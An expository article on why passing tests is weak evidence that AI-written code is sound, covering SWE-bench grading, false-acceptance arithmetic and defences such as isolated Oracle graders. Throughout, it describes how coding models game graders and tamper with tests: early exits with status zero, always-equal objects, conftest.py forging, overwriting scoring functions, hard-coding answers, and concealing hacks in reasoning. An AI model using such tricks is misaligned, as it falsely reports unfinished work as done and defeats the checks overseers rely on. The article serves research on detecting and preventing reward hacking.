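# Compromised graders, altered tests and flaky suites as limits on accepting AI-written code by its tests

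## What a test-based acceptance gate is and what a pass shows

A test-based acceptance gate is a rule that admits code only if it passes a given set of tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Software teams have long used such gates to decide which changes may enter a shared codebase. Teams now rely on these gates more because AI coding agents (language models that read a repository, edit its files and run commands in it) write code much faster than people can review it. For much of that code, a passing test suite is the main, and sometimes the only, evidence that it works.

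A candidate is a code change submitted to a gate. It is sound if it meets the requirements of its task and defective if it doesn't. A gate passes or fails a candidate without measuring soundness directly, so the verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a pass for a defective candidate, and a false rejection is a fail for a sound one.

### One candidate, from bug report to verdict

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is probably the best-documented gate of this kind. It was built from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. Its creators kept merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers accepted) that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. About 90,000 pull requests yielded 2,294 tasks.

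OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, as an example of a good task. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that human developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. In the SymPy task, a user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code tried to read a variable before assigning it.

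The agent gets the text of that report and the complete SymPy repository as it stood just before a human developer fixed the bug. It can edit any of the files. The candidate is the patch it produces, a text file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add.

The agent does not get the tests that the human developer wrote alongside the fix. Those are hidden tests, which the benchmark withholds until grading. The project's older tests sit in the snapshot, where the agent can read and run them, so they are visible tests. The benchmark also withholds the developer's own fix, the reference solution. For the SymPy bug the hidden test contains this line:

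`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

In other words, the function must return the right fraction where it used to crash. The grading code that SWE-bench now uses, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents, takes the patch through five steps:

1. It starts a fresh container, an isolated and disposable environment with the project's dependencies already installed.
2. It copies the patch in and applies it to the snapshot, trying up to four variants of the patching command and resetting the files between attempts. If none of them works, the task counts as unsolved.
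3. It copies in a script that puts the task's tests in place and runs them under a time limit.
4. It saves everything the run prints to a log. A parser written for that project's test tool converts the log into a table of test names and outcomes.
5. It compares the table with two lists of required tests and writes down the verdict.

The grader is everything that turns a candidate and a test set into a verdict, from the container to the parser. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* that a verdict depends on the container image, cached packages, network access, the list of required tests and the available computing resources, as well as on the patch.

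The two lists in the last step define SWE-bench's pass conditions. Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's tests once without the reference solution and once with it. They listed tests that failed the first time and passed the second as FAIL_TO_PASS, and tests that passed both times as PASS_TO_PASS. A candidate resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. The fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone, while the pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks that a patch fixes the reported problem.

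The harness records a "partial" status for a patch that makes some of the fail-to-pass tests pass and breaks nothing, but only the full status counts as resolved. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses the same protocol, so it counts patches that fix only part of the bug, patches that break something else and attempts that never produced a valid patch all as failures.

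The reference solution must also pass this procedure before the task enters the benchmark. This check is useful because a gate that rejects a known correct fix is broken. But Ding and colleagues point out that it validates only that one solution. A different correct fix may still fail, for instance because it needs a version of a package that the grader never installed.

### Four uses of the same verdict

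The oldest use of a test-based gate is deciding whether to merge a change. A server runs the test suite on each proposed change, and the maintainers don't merge it until every required test passes. Every SWE-bench reference solution is a change that some project's maintainers merged. The individual verdict matters in this use because a false acceptance puts a bug into a specific product, though a human reviewer, if there is one, may still catch it.

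Ranking models is a newer use of these gates. A model's score on a benchmark such as SWE-bench is the percentage of tasks whose gate its candidates pass. In the paper that introduced SWE-bench, the best model tested, Claude 2, passed 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the leading score on the Verified subset was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to tests that reject correct fixes and models that had seen the solutions in training. The company recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI uses such results in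 deployment and safety decisions, so a misleading score can distort those decisions as well as leaderboard rankings.

The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes such a setup. Its pipeline turns GitHub pull requests into tasks much as SWE-bench does, and a grading script's pass or fail becomes the reward. The team keeps a script only if it fails on the buggy repository and passes on the repaired one. During training, every false acceptance reinforces wrong behaviour and every false rejection penalises right behaviour. The model also adapts to the gate, which doesn't happen on this scale with merge gates in ordinary software teams. If there is an easier way to pass than solving the task, training will tend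 to find it and strengthen it. Passing this way is usually called reward hacking.

Finally, a self-improving agent can use the verdicts to choose among versions of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that modifies its own program and keeps an archive of the resulting versions. The released archive, which Ding and colleagues re-examined, holds 245 versions. Each version's score is the fraction of its SWE-bench Verified tasks that it resolved. The best version resolved 100 of 200 tasks, and the runner-up among those tested on all 200 resolved 87. A wrong verdict on one patch can affect later versions of the agent, because they descend from versions that scored well.

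The same pass can therefore be acceptable for one use and a problem for another. Suppose an agent finds the developer's published fix on the web and submits a copy. The code is sound, so a merge gate can accept it. But a leaderboard would credit the model with a repair it did not work out, and a training run would reward it for searching for answers. All four uses need a pass to mean at least that the code is sound, and the rest of the argument concerns that minimum.

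### From "it passed" to "it is sound"

Getting from the verdict to the conclusion takes four premises. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

- The grader is honest, meaning that the verdict comes from running the intended comparison on the candidate's behaviour. It fails if, say, the patch contains code that prints its own "PASSED" lines into the log that the grader reads.
- The tests are the intended ones. An agent could edit the `kernS` assertion to expect whatever its broken function returns, and an untouched test runner would then correctly report a pass.
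- The verdict is repeatable. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, one Python patch that the official evaluation had rejected failed eight of nine runs in matching configurations and passed the other one.
- The tests check enough. A patch that recognises the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returns a stored answer satisfies the SymPy assertion shown above, and leaves the function broken for every other input that triggers the bug.

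A comment in SWE-bench's grading code describes the trick of forging log lines, and the code around it checks the log against the test command's exit status, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends (zero for success). If the exit status indicates an error but the log shows no failed test, the harness discards the log and the candidate fails. This catches a simple forgery, though presumably not one that also controls the exit status. A grader can also be corrupted unintentionally. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* warns that results are cached under the name of the run, so anyone who submits a new patch under an old name gets the old patch's verdict, and the new patch is never run.

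The premise about intended tests also covers tests that never run. The SWE-bench harness counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure. According to another comment in its code, a patch that made all of those tests skip would otherwise be marked as fully resolved. The harness does not count a skipped pass-to-pass test as a regression, so it requires stronger evidence that a patch fixes the issue than that it breaks nothing else.

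Restoring the original tests before grading can cause a grader to reject valid work. A model might rename a function and update the tests to match, which can be entirely consistent, but its code will fail when the restored tests use the old name. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, says that its prompt tells the model not to modify the tests because of concern about false rejections.

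Test results for the same code can change because of flakiness or drift. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, even though the code is the same. Flakiness is the most likely explanation for the patch that passed one run in nine, although Ding and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Drift is a lasting change of verdict on the same code, caused by a change in the environment or the list of required tests. Seven failures recorded in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive became passes, with no change to the patches, after a benchmark revision removed one required test.

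A patch can pass a task's tests and still behave differently from the reference solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly? (2025)* generated additional tests and found such differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. This figure is not a defect rate, since two correct programs may differ in behaviour that the task leaves open. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, warn that reported scores may be too high, because a patch can pass and still introduce bugs that the existing tests miss.

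All four premises are about passes, so inferring that code is defective because it failed needs a separate argument. In one SWE-bench Verified task from the project Pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. A correct solution that uses a different name crashes before the tests compare any results. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that one of its models had often failed and found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These tasks were selected for difficulty, so the figure should not be read as a rate for the whole benchmark. But a gate can be too strict with some candidates and too lax with others, even on the same task.

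### Why more tests cannot repair a compromised gate

When a team distrusts a gate, the natural response is to add tests. A little arithmetic shows how far that can go.

Suppose a defective candidate compromises the gate with probability *c*. Compromise here means that the pass no longer depends on what the code does, whether because the candidate has corrupted the grader or because it has neutralised the tests. With the remaining probability, 1 − *c*, the gate works as designed, and the defective candidate slips through anyway with probability *a*, because the tests miss the defect or an unreliable test happens to pass. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

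P(pass | defective) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

More and better tests push *a* towards zero but don't change *c*, because in the compromised cases the new tests' comparisons don't affect the verdict. Even with *a* at zero, the formula gives a false acceptance rate of *c*, so adding tests can't bring the rate below that.

What a user of the gate usually wants to know is the reverse probability: given a pass, how likely is the candidate to be sound? That also depends on the share of candidates that are defective, *d*, and on the rate at which sound candidates pass, *s*. By Bayes' rule,

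P(sound | pass) = (1 − *d*)*s* / [(1 − *d*)*s* + *d*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*)]

Suppose half of 10,000 candidates are defective and sound ones pass 95% of the time, so 4,750 sound candidates pass. The median SWE-bench task has 52 required tests, which would reject about 5% of sound candidates even if each test wrongly failed only once in a thousand runs, independently of the others. Suppose also that *a* is 1%.

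If nobody compromises the gate, 50 of the 5,000 defective candidates pass, and 4,750 of the 4,800 passes are sound, or 99.0%. If *c* is 5%, 250 defective candidates pass because the gate is compromised, and about 48 of the remaining 4,750 pass because the tests miss their defects. The share of passes that are sound falls to 94.1%. Perfect tests would reduce *a* to zero and reject those 48, but the other 250 would still pass, so the share would rise only to 95%. That is a gain of less than one percentage point, while securing the gate without improving the tests would add almost five.

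The mix of sound and defective candidates also matters a great deal. The table repeats the calculation for a harder set of tasks, where four in five candidates are defective, and adds a row with a higher rate of compromise. Sound candidates pass 95% of the time in every row.

| Compromise rate *c* | Slip-through rate *a* | Defective candidates that pass | Passes that are sound, if half of candidates are defective | Passes that are sound, if four in five are defective |
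|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 5.95% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 20.8% | 82.0% | 53.3% |

On the harder tasks, a 5% compromise rate means that one pass in five is false. This is a problem because people most want to know whether an agent has succeeded when the task is hard.

For a leaderboard, the relevant number is the overall pass rate. In the half-and-half example, it rises from 48.0% to 50.5% when *c* goes from zero to 5%, even though the model solves the same number of tasks. A gain of 2.5 points can look like progress, because the leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the half-year before OpenAI dropped it. For a training run, the relevant measure is the make-up of the undeserved rewards, about 84% of which come from compromise when *c* is 5% and *a* is 1%.

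Retries raise the chance of accepting defective code. Suppose an agent keeps submitting new defective candidates for one task until one passes, and assume, somewhat artificially, that the outcomes are independent. With *c* at zero and *a* at 1%, the chance that at least one of ten candidates passes is about 10%. With *a* still at 1% and *c* at 5%, it is about 46%.

The formula makes two questionable simplifying assumptions. It treats compromise as all or nothing, but an agent that has altered only the tests it can see has not neutralised the hidden ones. Additional hidden tests do help in that case, so part of what looks like *c* would really belong in *a*. The formula also treats *c* as constant. That may be a fair approximation for a model that doesn't learn from the verdicts, but under reinforcement learning, compromise earns the same reward as a real solution, so training can raise *c*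 from one round to the next. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model grows more capable. If that is right, a value of *c* measured before training is a poor guide to its value afterwards, and the gate has to be checked again for each new version of the model.

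## Grader compromise

Grader compromise means that the verdict no longer comes from running the intended comparison on the candidate's behaviour. The term applies whether or not the model meant to cheat, and whether or not the code is good. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) take a similar approach in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, which studies agents that rewrite their own programs. They classify each edit by comparing the program before and after it, without considering the model's intent or whether the edit helped. In their opening example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 just before the program saves it.

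### Compromise, tampering and overfitting

As the `kernS` examples showed, a defective candidate can get past an honest grader too, either through edited tests or by special-casing the inputs that the tests use, which is a form of overfitting. In principle, two reruns can tell tampering, compromise and overfitting apart:

1. Restore the original tests, the data they compare against and the rules that select which of them run, then grade the same candidate again. If the pass turns into a fail, the cause was test tampering.
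2. If it still passes, run the original tests under a grader that the candidate cannot influence. If the pass now turns into a fail, the candidate had compromised the first grader.

A defective candidate that survives both reruns has passed honestly, on tests that check too little. Flaky tests can muddy the procedure.

Published taxonomies classify these failures slightly differently. *The Verification Horizon* also separates harness tampering, tampering with tests and overfitting to visible tests, but it puts changes to test selection in the first category and added skips in the second. Both are test tampering in the terms used here, because a required test doesn't run and an uncompromised grader can record that. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, rates confirmed harness tampering as critical and special-casing as one level less severe. It accepts signs of intent in the agent's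 transcript only as supporting evidence. Its critical list also includes code that detects a test environment and behaves differently there, which is harder to classify. This is overfitting under the definition above because the grader still compares what the candidate actually returned, even though users will get different behaviour from what was tested.

Broad definitions also produce large counts. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit published runs of self-improving agents, and it flagged 63.1% of the iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine. But their definition of "harness tampering" includes lost records of where a result came from, missing items and overstepped permissions, and much of that doesn't involve a grader. The auditing model also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits the researchers had planted as controls.

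### What a candidate can reach

The grader has to run the candidate code to observe what it does, and that code can do anything its process has permission to do. The table lists what a verdict usually depends on.

| What the verdict depends on | What the grader's design assumes | Can a candidate reach it from inside the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Exit status of the test process | Zero means the tests ran and passed | Yes, if it runs in that process |
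| Equality comparison | "Equal" means the values match | Yes, if it returns a live object and not plain data |
| Scoring functions | The grader's own code does the scoring | Yes, if it can redefine them in the same program |
| Configuration files | The test runner works as its operator set it up | Yes, if the runner loads files that the candidate supplies |
| Logs and result files | They record what the tests found | Printed logs, yes; result files, if its process may write to them |
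| System programs, such as the shell or the Python interpreter | They are the standard versions | Only with permission to replace them, which code running as administrator has |
| Downloaded packages | They are the intended versions | Yes, if the candidate's dependency list decides what the grader installs |
| Log parser and list of required tests | Nobody has altered them | Not directly, if they sit outside the container, but the candidate can still influence the log that the parser reads |

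Running the tests in a fresh container, as SWE-bench does, removes some of these openings. For example, if the agent replaced a system program, the replacement stays on the agent's machine. The patch still runs beside the tests, though, so the openings that need only running code remain. In April 2026 a Berkeley team audited eight prominent agent benchmarks, and its exploit agent scored 100% or close to it on six of them without solving any tasks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

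### Three assumptions and how they break

Much of the experimental work concerns three mechanisms for compromising pytest, a widely used Python test runner. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied them in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) and found that models that learned such hacks in training also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

An exit status of zero is evidence of success only if the test runner reached the end and set the status itself. Code under test can end the whole process early with status zero, before any assertion runs. A grader that reads only the exit status would record a pass, while one that looks up every required test by name would find the results missing.

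A typical assertion compares the value that the candidate returned with the expected one. Python lets objects define what counts as equal to them, so a candidate can pass by returning an always-equal object, which counts as equal to everything. The run finishes, every assertion executes, and the log accurately records that each comparison came out true. Cross-checking the log against the exit status doesn't expose the problem, because the two agree. Converting the returned value to plain data before comparing it helps.

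The third mechanism breaks the assumption that reports reflect results. Pytest automatically loads `conftest.py` files from the directory it works in, and code in them can change the outcomes pytest records. Projects use these files legitimately, for instance to share set-up code between tests. But a candidate that includes its own `conftest.py` can make pytest record a pass even though the test's assertion ran correctly and failed. The exit status changes too, because pytest derives it from the same reports.

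### Training models on a leaky grader

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built one grader that is vulnerable to all three mechanisms and another that blocks them. The "leaky" evaluator puts the model's solution and any extra files it wrote into one directory, adds a test file with at most ten assertions, and runs pytest there. The "strict" evaluator loads the solution in a separate process without pytest, calls the required function on the same inputs, and compares the results with the expected outputs as text. An early exit then counts as a failure because it leaves no return value, an always-equal object passes only if its text matches the expected output, and nothing loads the configuration file.

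A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if a scanner finds one of the mechanisms in its code, it passes the leaky evaluator, and it fails the strict one. The scanner's finding is not enough by itself, because the suspicious code might never execute or the solution might be correct without it. Disagreement between the evaluators is not enough either, because the strict one may reject a submission for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand, half early exits and half configuration files, and all were genuine. This is good evidence that the criterion produces few false positives, but it doesn't show how many hacks the criterion misses. Those it misses include hard-coded answers, which pass both evaluators because both use the same inputs.

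The team trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The material was 1,461 hard competitive-programming problems, with another 163 held out. The reward for each response was

*R* = 4 × *E* × *T* + *F*

where *E* is the leaky verdict (1 or 0), *T* is 1 if the response contains a complete reasoning block, and *F* is a formatting score between 0 and 1. The strict verdict played no part in training, so the gap between the two pass rates shows how far the reward had drifted from solving problems.

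In one setting, the prompt described the three mechanisms, and its framing ranged from asking the model to use them to forbidding their use. Under every framing, the leaky pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prohibitions delayed the hacking and reduced it somewhat but did not prevent it.

The other setting is closer to how a model might pick up such knowledge in practice. Before the reinforcement learning, the team trained the models on about 47,000 synthetic documents about test environments, built around statements that these tricks exist and are misaligned behaviour. Ordinary instruction tuning followed, with examples that mentioned the hacks removed, and the training prompt did not mention them either. The leaky pass rate still rose above the strict one in all four models, and the three mechanisms accounted for most of the gap. Gemma and Llama mostly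 used early exit, the larger Qwen model mostly used the configuration file, and the smaller one started using early exit later and did so less often. The two Qwen models' strict passes came mainly from hard-coded test cases, so even the strict pass rate overstated how many problems they had solved.

The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their hacking. In the document setting, it concealed or disguised about 30% of the confirmed hacks by the Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma.

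It is less clear how far this result generalises. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most configurations. With documents alone, only the two Olmo models did, which may be because the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's own post-training. The problems in Hu and colleagues' study were also very hard for models of that size, so honest work seldom earned the main reward. That study shows that training on a leaky grader can teach a model to compromise it, even when the model's knowledge of how to do so came labelled as misconduct. It does not estimate how often a stronger model would do the same on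 easier problems.

### Spread to other agents

Hu and colleagues then used two of the trained models as sources, the larger Qwen model (configuration file) and Gemma (early exit), and paired them with target models that had not had this training. In the simplest test, the target received up to ten of the source's passing solutions to other problems, described as the team's earlier work, and wrote its own solution to a new one. In a second test, a target whose first attempt failed could revise it for up to eight rounds using the test output. In a third, the source wrote a plan in plain language, which it could revise after failures, and the target turned the plan into code.

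The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks for eight of the fourteen targets. The first two columns count single submissions. The other two count problems on which the target produced at least one hack in several attempts, and the feedback column leaves out problems that the target passed on the first try.

| Target | Ten examples, configuration-file source | Ten examples, early-exit source | Ten examples plus feedback, configuration-file source | Plans from configuration-file source |
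|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 36.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 8.7 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 44.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 40.9 |

A 14-billion-parameter model thus got much stronger models to compromise the grader using only examples. The configuration file spread more than the early exit did. Hu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because such a file looks like reusable test infrastructure, whereas a bare exit call has no apparent connection to the problem. With plans from an untrained planner, the rate was 1% or less for every target.

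A model with a low figure in one column may still hack under other conditions. Llama-3.3-70B copied nothing from the examples but carried out hacking plans on 41% of the problems, so it could evidently hack when told to. GPT-5.5 rarely hacked at the first attempt but did so on about a quarter of the problems it had initially failed. The feedback figures for these targets are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 17 percentage points between runs, because the stronger models failed few problems initially.

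Hacks can also persist after the source has gone. In the chain experiments each agent learned from the passing solutions of the agent before it, and only the first saw the source's work. Suppose a small share *x* of the solutions passed on are hacks and each agent sees *k* solutions. The chance of seeing a hack is then roughly *kx*. If an agent that sees one hack produces another with probability *θ*, and an agent that sees none produces an ordinary passing solution with probability *u*, the share of hacks among the next agent's passing solutions is about

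*x*′ ≈ (*kθ*/*u*) *x*

The hacks multiply if *kθ*/*u* is above one and die out if it is below one. Harder problems raise this factor because they lower *u*, leaving fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. On the full set of problems, the hacks generally became less common along the chain. On hard problems, with five examples at a time, the estimated factor for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked examples carried comments justifying the hack, and below one when they did not. Such comments became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain, although nobody had asked for them.

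### What code review removed

The simplest remedy is to have someone read the code. Hu and colleagues tested this with the planning set-up by requiring the coding model to check, before submitting, whether its solution really solved the problem. Hacking fell for every model tested, but most still produced some confirmed hacks.

A separate reviewing model did better and blocked most hacks, but most reviewers accepted more hacks when the prompt added that all tests had passed. The compromised verdict made the review less reliable, so a reviewer should probably judge the code without seeing the verdict. When the reviewer's objections went back to the planner and coder for another try, every reviewer reduced the number of hacks that got through, several to zero or almost zero.

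When the team manually checked the solutions that had passed the strict evaluator, it found that reviewers had rejected genuine ones. Even the reviewers that let almost no hacks through did this. Some false rejections may be acceptable, because a reviewer need not be perfect to stop hacks from spreading. A reviewer multiplies the factor *kθ*/*u* by the ratio of its acceptance rate for hacks to its acceptance rate for other passing solutions. To bring 3.40 below one, it has to accept hacks less than about 29% as often as the rest. That is enough to keep a few hacks from multiplying, but a merge gate with the same reviewer could still admit many.

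### Hard cases for the definition

Pytest is one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. The candidate for a pytest task is a modified test runner, and the grader uses that modified copy to run the tests. If the reported bug concerns how pytest records skipped tests, any sound fix changes the reports from which the grader derives its verdict, so a rule against modifying the runner would reject every sound candidate. The definition is a better standard than that rule because it counts the fix as compromising nothing as long as the verdict still depends on whether pytest now behaves as required. However, a broken pytest that records every test as passed would also record its own tests as passed, and nothing inside that run could expose the fault. An unmodified copy would have to supervise the run and treat the modified one only as the program under test.

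Legitimate edits to test configuration are more common. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent working on qutebrowser, a web browser, that planned to add a marker to skip certain tests on versions of an underlying library that lack a feature they need. Maintainers routinely make such edits, but the same edit can also hide a failure. Whether it is tampering depends on its effect in the grader's environment. If the library version there has the feature, the required tests still run and the marker changes nothing. The edit is tampering if the marker removes a required test that should have run. Other configuration changes, such as a longer time limit for a slow test, can also leave the comparison intact.

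The Qwen Team's training data suggest that a rule based only on which files changed would flag many edits that achieve nothing. Attempts that changed the harness or execution environment passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The lower rate doesn't show that the edits are harmless, because the team had already hardened the environment and agents may edit the configuration mainly when they are stuck.

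The last case is a sound candidate that also contains a bypass. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines hacking by what the agent does, so an agent that edits the test files has hacked even if its answer is correct. Hu and colleagues judge by the outcome, so they do not count a correct solution with an unnecessary early exit as a confirmed hack. Under the definition used here, the grader is compromised whenever the bypass determines the verdict, but the pass is not a false acceptance because the code is sound.

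In one training environment built from LeetCode programming problems, the grader calls a scoring function by name, and the model's answer can replace that function by defining another with the same name. The prompt mentions the name but not the loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, hacked the grader or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without countermeasures, the model found the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After training, in an evaluation that varied the function's name, 79% of the answers failed the real tests and passed only the model's replacement. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the scoring function.

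A merge gate could accept the code in that 14% once someone had removed the bypass. The compromise rate *c* in the earlier calculation excludes these answers because it covers only defective candidates. They matter more in a training run, because the reward reinforces the bypass along with the correct solution. When a perfect detector removed every wrong-answer hack from the training data, the habit of replacing the scoring function persisted and grew among the correct answers, and the trained model still hacked 0.9% of the time. Penalising the wrong-answer hacks instead of removing them kept the rate at about zero.

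## Grading in an independent environment

Reviewers and detectors look for a bypass in the candidate, while grading in an independent environment limits what a bypass can affect. An independent environment is a grading machine or container that the agent never controlled and that takes only the candidate from the agent's machine. The full design has one boundary between the agent's machine and the grader, and a second inside the grader, between the candidate's running code and whatever decides the verdict. Many otherwise careful graders lack the second boundary.

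### Moving the candidate to a clean machine

When a coding agent finishes, its container may hold edited tests, extra packages, changed shell settings and background processes as well as the solution. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software engineering agents, describes a typical way to keep these out of grading. The pipeline extracts the agent's source patch and removes unsupported binary content and known by-products of the container image. It then starts a fresh sandbox from the same image, resets the repository to the original revision and applies only the cleaned patch. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes the same procedure for a production coding agent.

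An independent grader's security depends partly on what it accepts as the candidate. Not every task ends in a patch, so some graders copy a list of files from the agent's container instead. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) draft this list by running the reference solution and noting which files it changes. They warn that too broad a list can carry tampered inputs or executable dependencies into the grader.

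In one attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent replaces a download utility. The test set-up later calls the replacement, which installs a modified test runner that always reports success. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a grading framework that defeats this attack by copying only from the directories meant to hold the agent's work. The replacement lies outside them, so it never reaches the grader. A compiled file may also not correspond to the source beside it, so the graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuild the program from the agent's sources and ignore any binary in the workspace.

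The tests are added only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot read the hidden tests or edit the copies used for grading. The agent's code can still do both when it runs, unless something else prevents it.

Even when each candidate gets a fresh container, code run in one test can affect later tests. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python side first and the compiled C program afterwards in the same environment, so the Python side can overwrite the C binary with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench prevents this attack by giving each test, or each group of tests that the benchmark runs together, its own copy of the environment.

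### Why a clean container is not enough

A clean container can be compromised once the candidate's code runs in it. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, grades in a separate environment, but it applies the agent's patch there before the tests run, along with any test-runner configuration the patch adds. A patch can contain early exits, always-equal objects and `conftest.py` files. Zeng and colleagues moved their graders into separate containers on clean images and hardened them repeatedly. Even so, Houlamy and colleagues report that the strongest attacker that could read the grader's code succeeded in 63% of its attempts on the Terminal-Bench tasks.

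These attacks use access that the grader itself grants, without escaping the container, so a stronger container wouldn't help much. Preventing them requires changing which process holds the expected answers and which process writes the verdict.

A modest form of independent grading uses ordinary user accounts. In *Multi-step SWE*, the agent's code builds and runs as an unprivileged user that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the file containing the reward. The grader ends all the agent's processes before it computes the reward, and it gives zero if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, so exiting early earns no reward. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) confines the candidate code to a directory that holds only that code and the interpreter. Each hidden test case runs in a child process that returns only its own answer, so text that the candidate prints can't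 be mistaken for a result.

In both designs the candidate still runs on the same machine as the answers, and file permissions keep them apart. SplitBench assumes that the candidate controls everything in its container and keeps the answers elsewhere. One DeepSWE task shows how. The agent must extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. In the original test, one file holds the expression, the expected value and the comparison, and it runs where the agent's code runs. The converted version splits the work:

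1. A trusted program outside the container, which Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle, holds the expressions and their expected values. It sends in only the expressions.
2. A small adapter inside the container runs the modified interpreter on each expression and returns what comes out, without judging it.
3. The framework checks that the reply is a single well-formed record within fixed size limits.
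4. The Oracle compares the returned values with the expected ones and decides the verdict.

The candidate can take over the adapter and send back anything, but a report that the tests passed has no effect because the Oracle reads only values. To pass, the candidate must produce correct outputs for inputs it first receives during grading, which usually requires solving the task if the tests are good.

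The candidate's reply is still hostile input. One early conversion used a number reported by the candidate to decide how much memory to allocate, so a huge number could have exhausted the host machine's memory. A reviewing agent found the flaw, and every Oracle now runs under a memory limit.

Houlamy and colleagues tried 429 tampering attacks on the converted tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. That zero is partly a matter of selection, because a conversion had to reject its attacks before the team admitted it. A separate campaign is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked each task with access to the grading code but not to the expected answers, and it completed 168 attempts. SplitBench rejected 126. None of the 42 passes came through a flaw in the framework:

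- 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks.
- 5 relied on answers that were already public.
- 1 came from a conversion error, a comment in the Oracle's code that gave away the answer.
- 3 faked the implementation.

In one of the faked cases, a library accepted line breaks inside header values, and the agent was supposed to make it reject them. The candidate left the library unfixed and replaced the adapter's function with one that returned a rejection whenever an input contained a line break. The returned values were right, and the Oracle can't detect how a candidate computed them.

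In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench makes an exception to this separation and accepts the original test runner's report for the regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A task can have thousands of these tests, and rewriting each one would take a lot of work. A candidate can forge those reports. It would still have to implement the requested feature, but it could hide that it broke existing ones.

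### Dependencies and the network

Most programs need other people's packages. If the grader downloads them at grading time, the verdict depends on what a server offers that day. Pinning means fixing the exact versions in advance, preferably by installing them in the container image. Harbor (2026), the task framework that Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE share, gives avoiding unreliable installation as one reason to use a separate grading sandbox with pre-installed packages.

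Restricting network access keeps the agent from looking up the published fix while it works. During grading, it also keeps the candidate code from fetching answers or sending the hidden tests to someone else. SplitBench allows the agent a short list of sites for each task and gives the grading container no network access.

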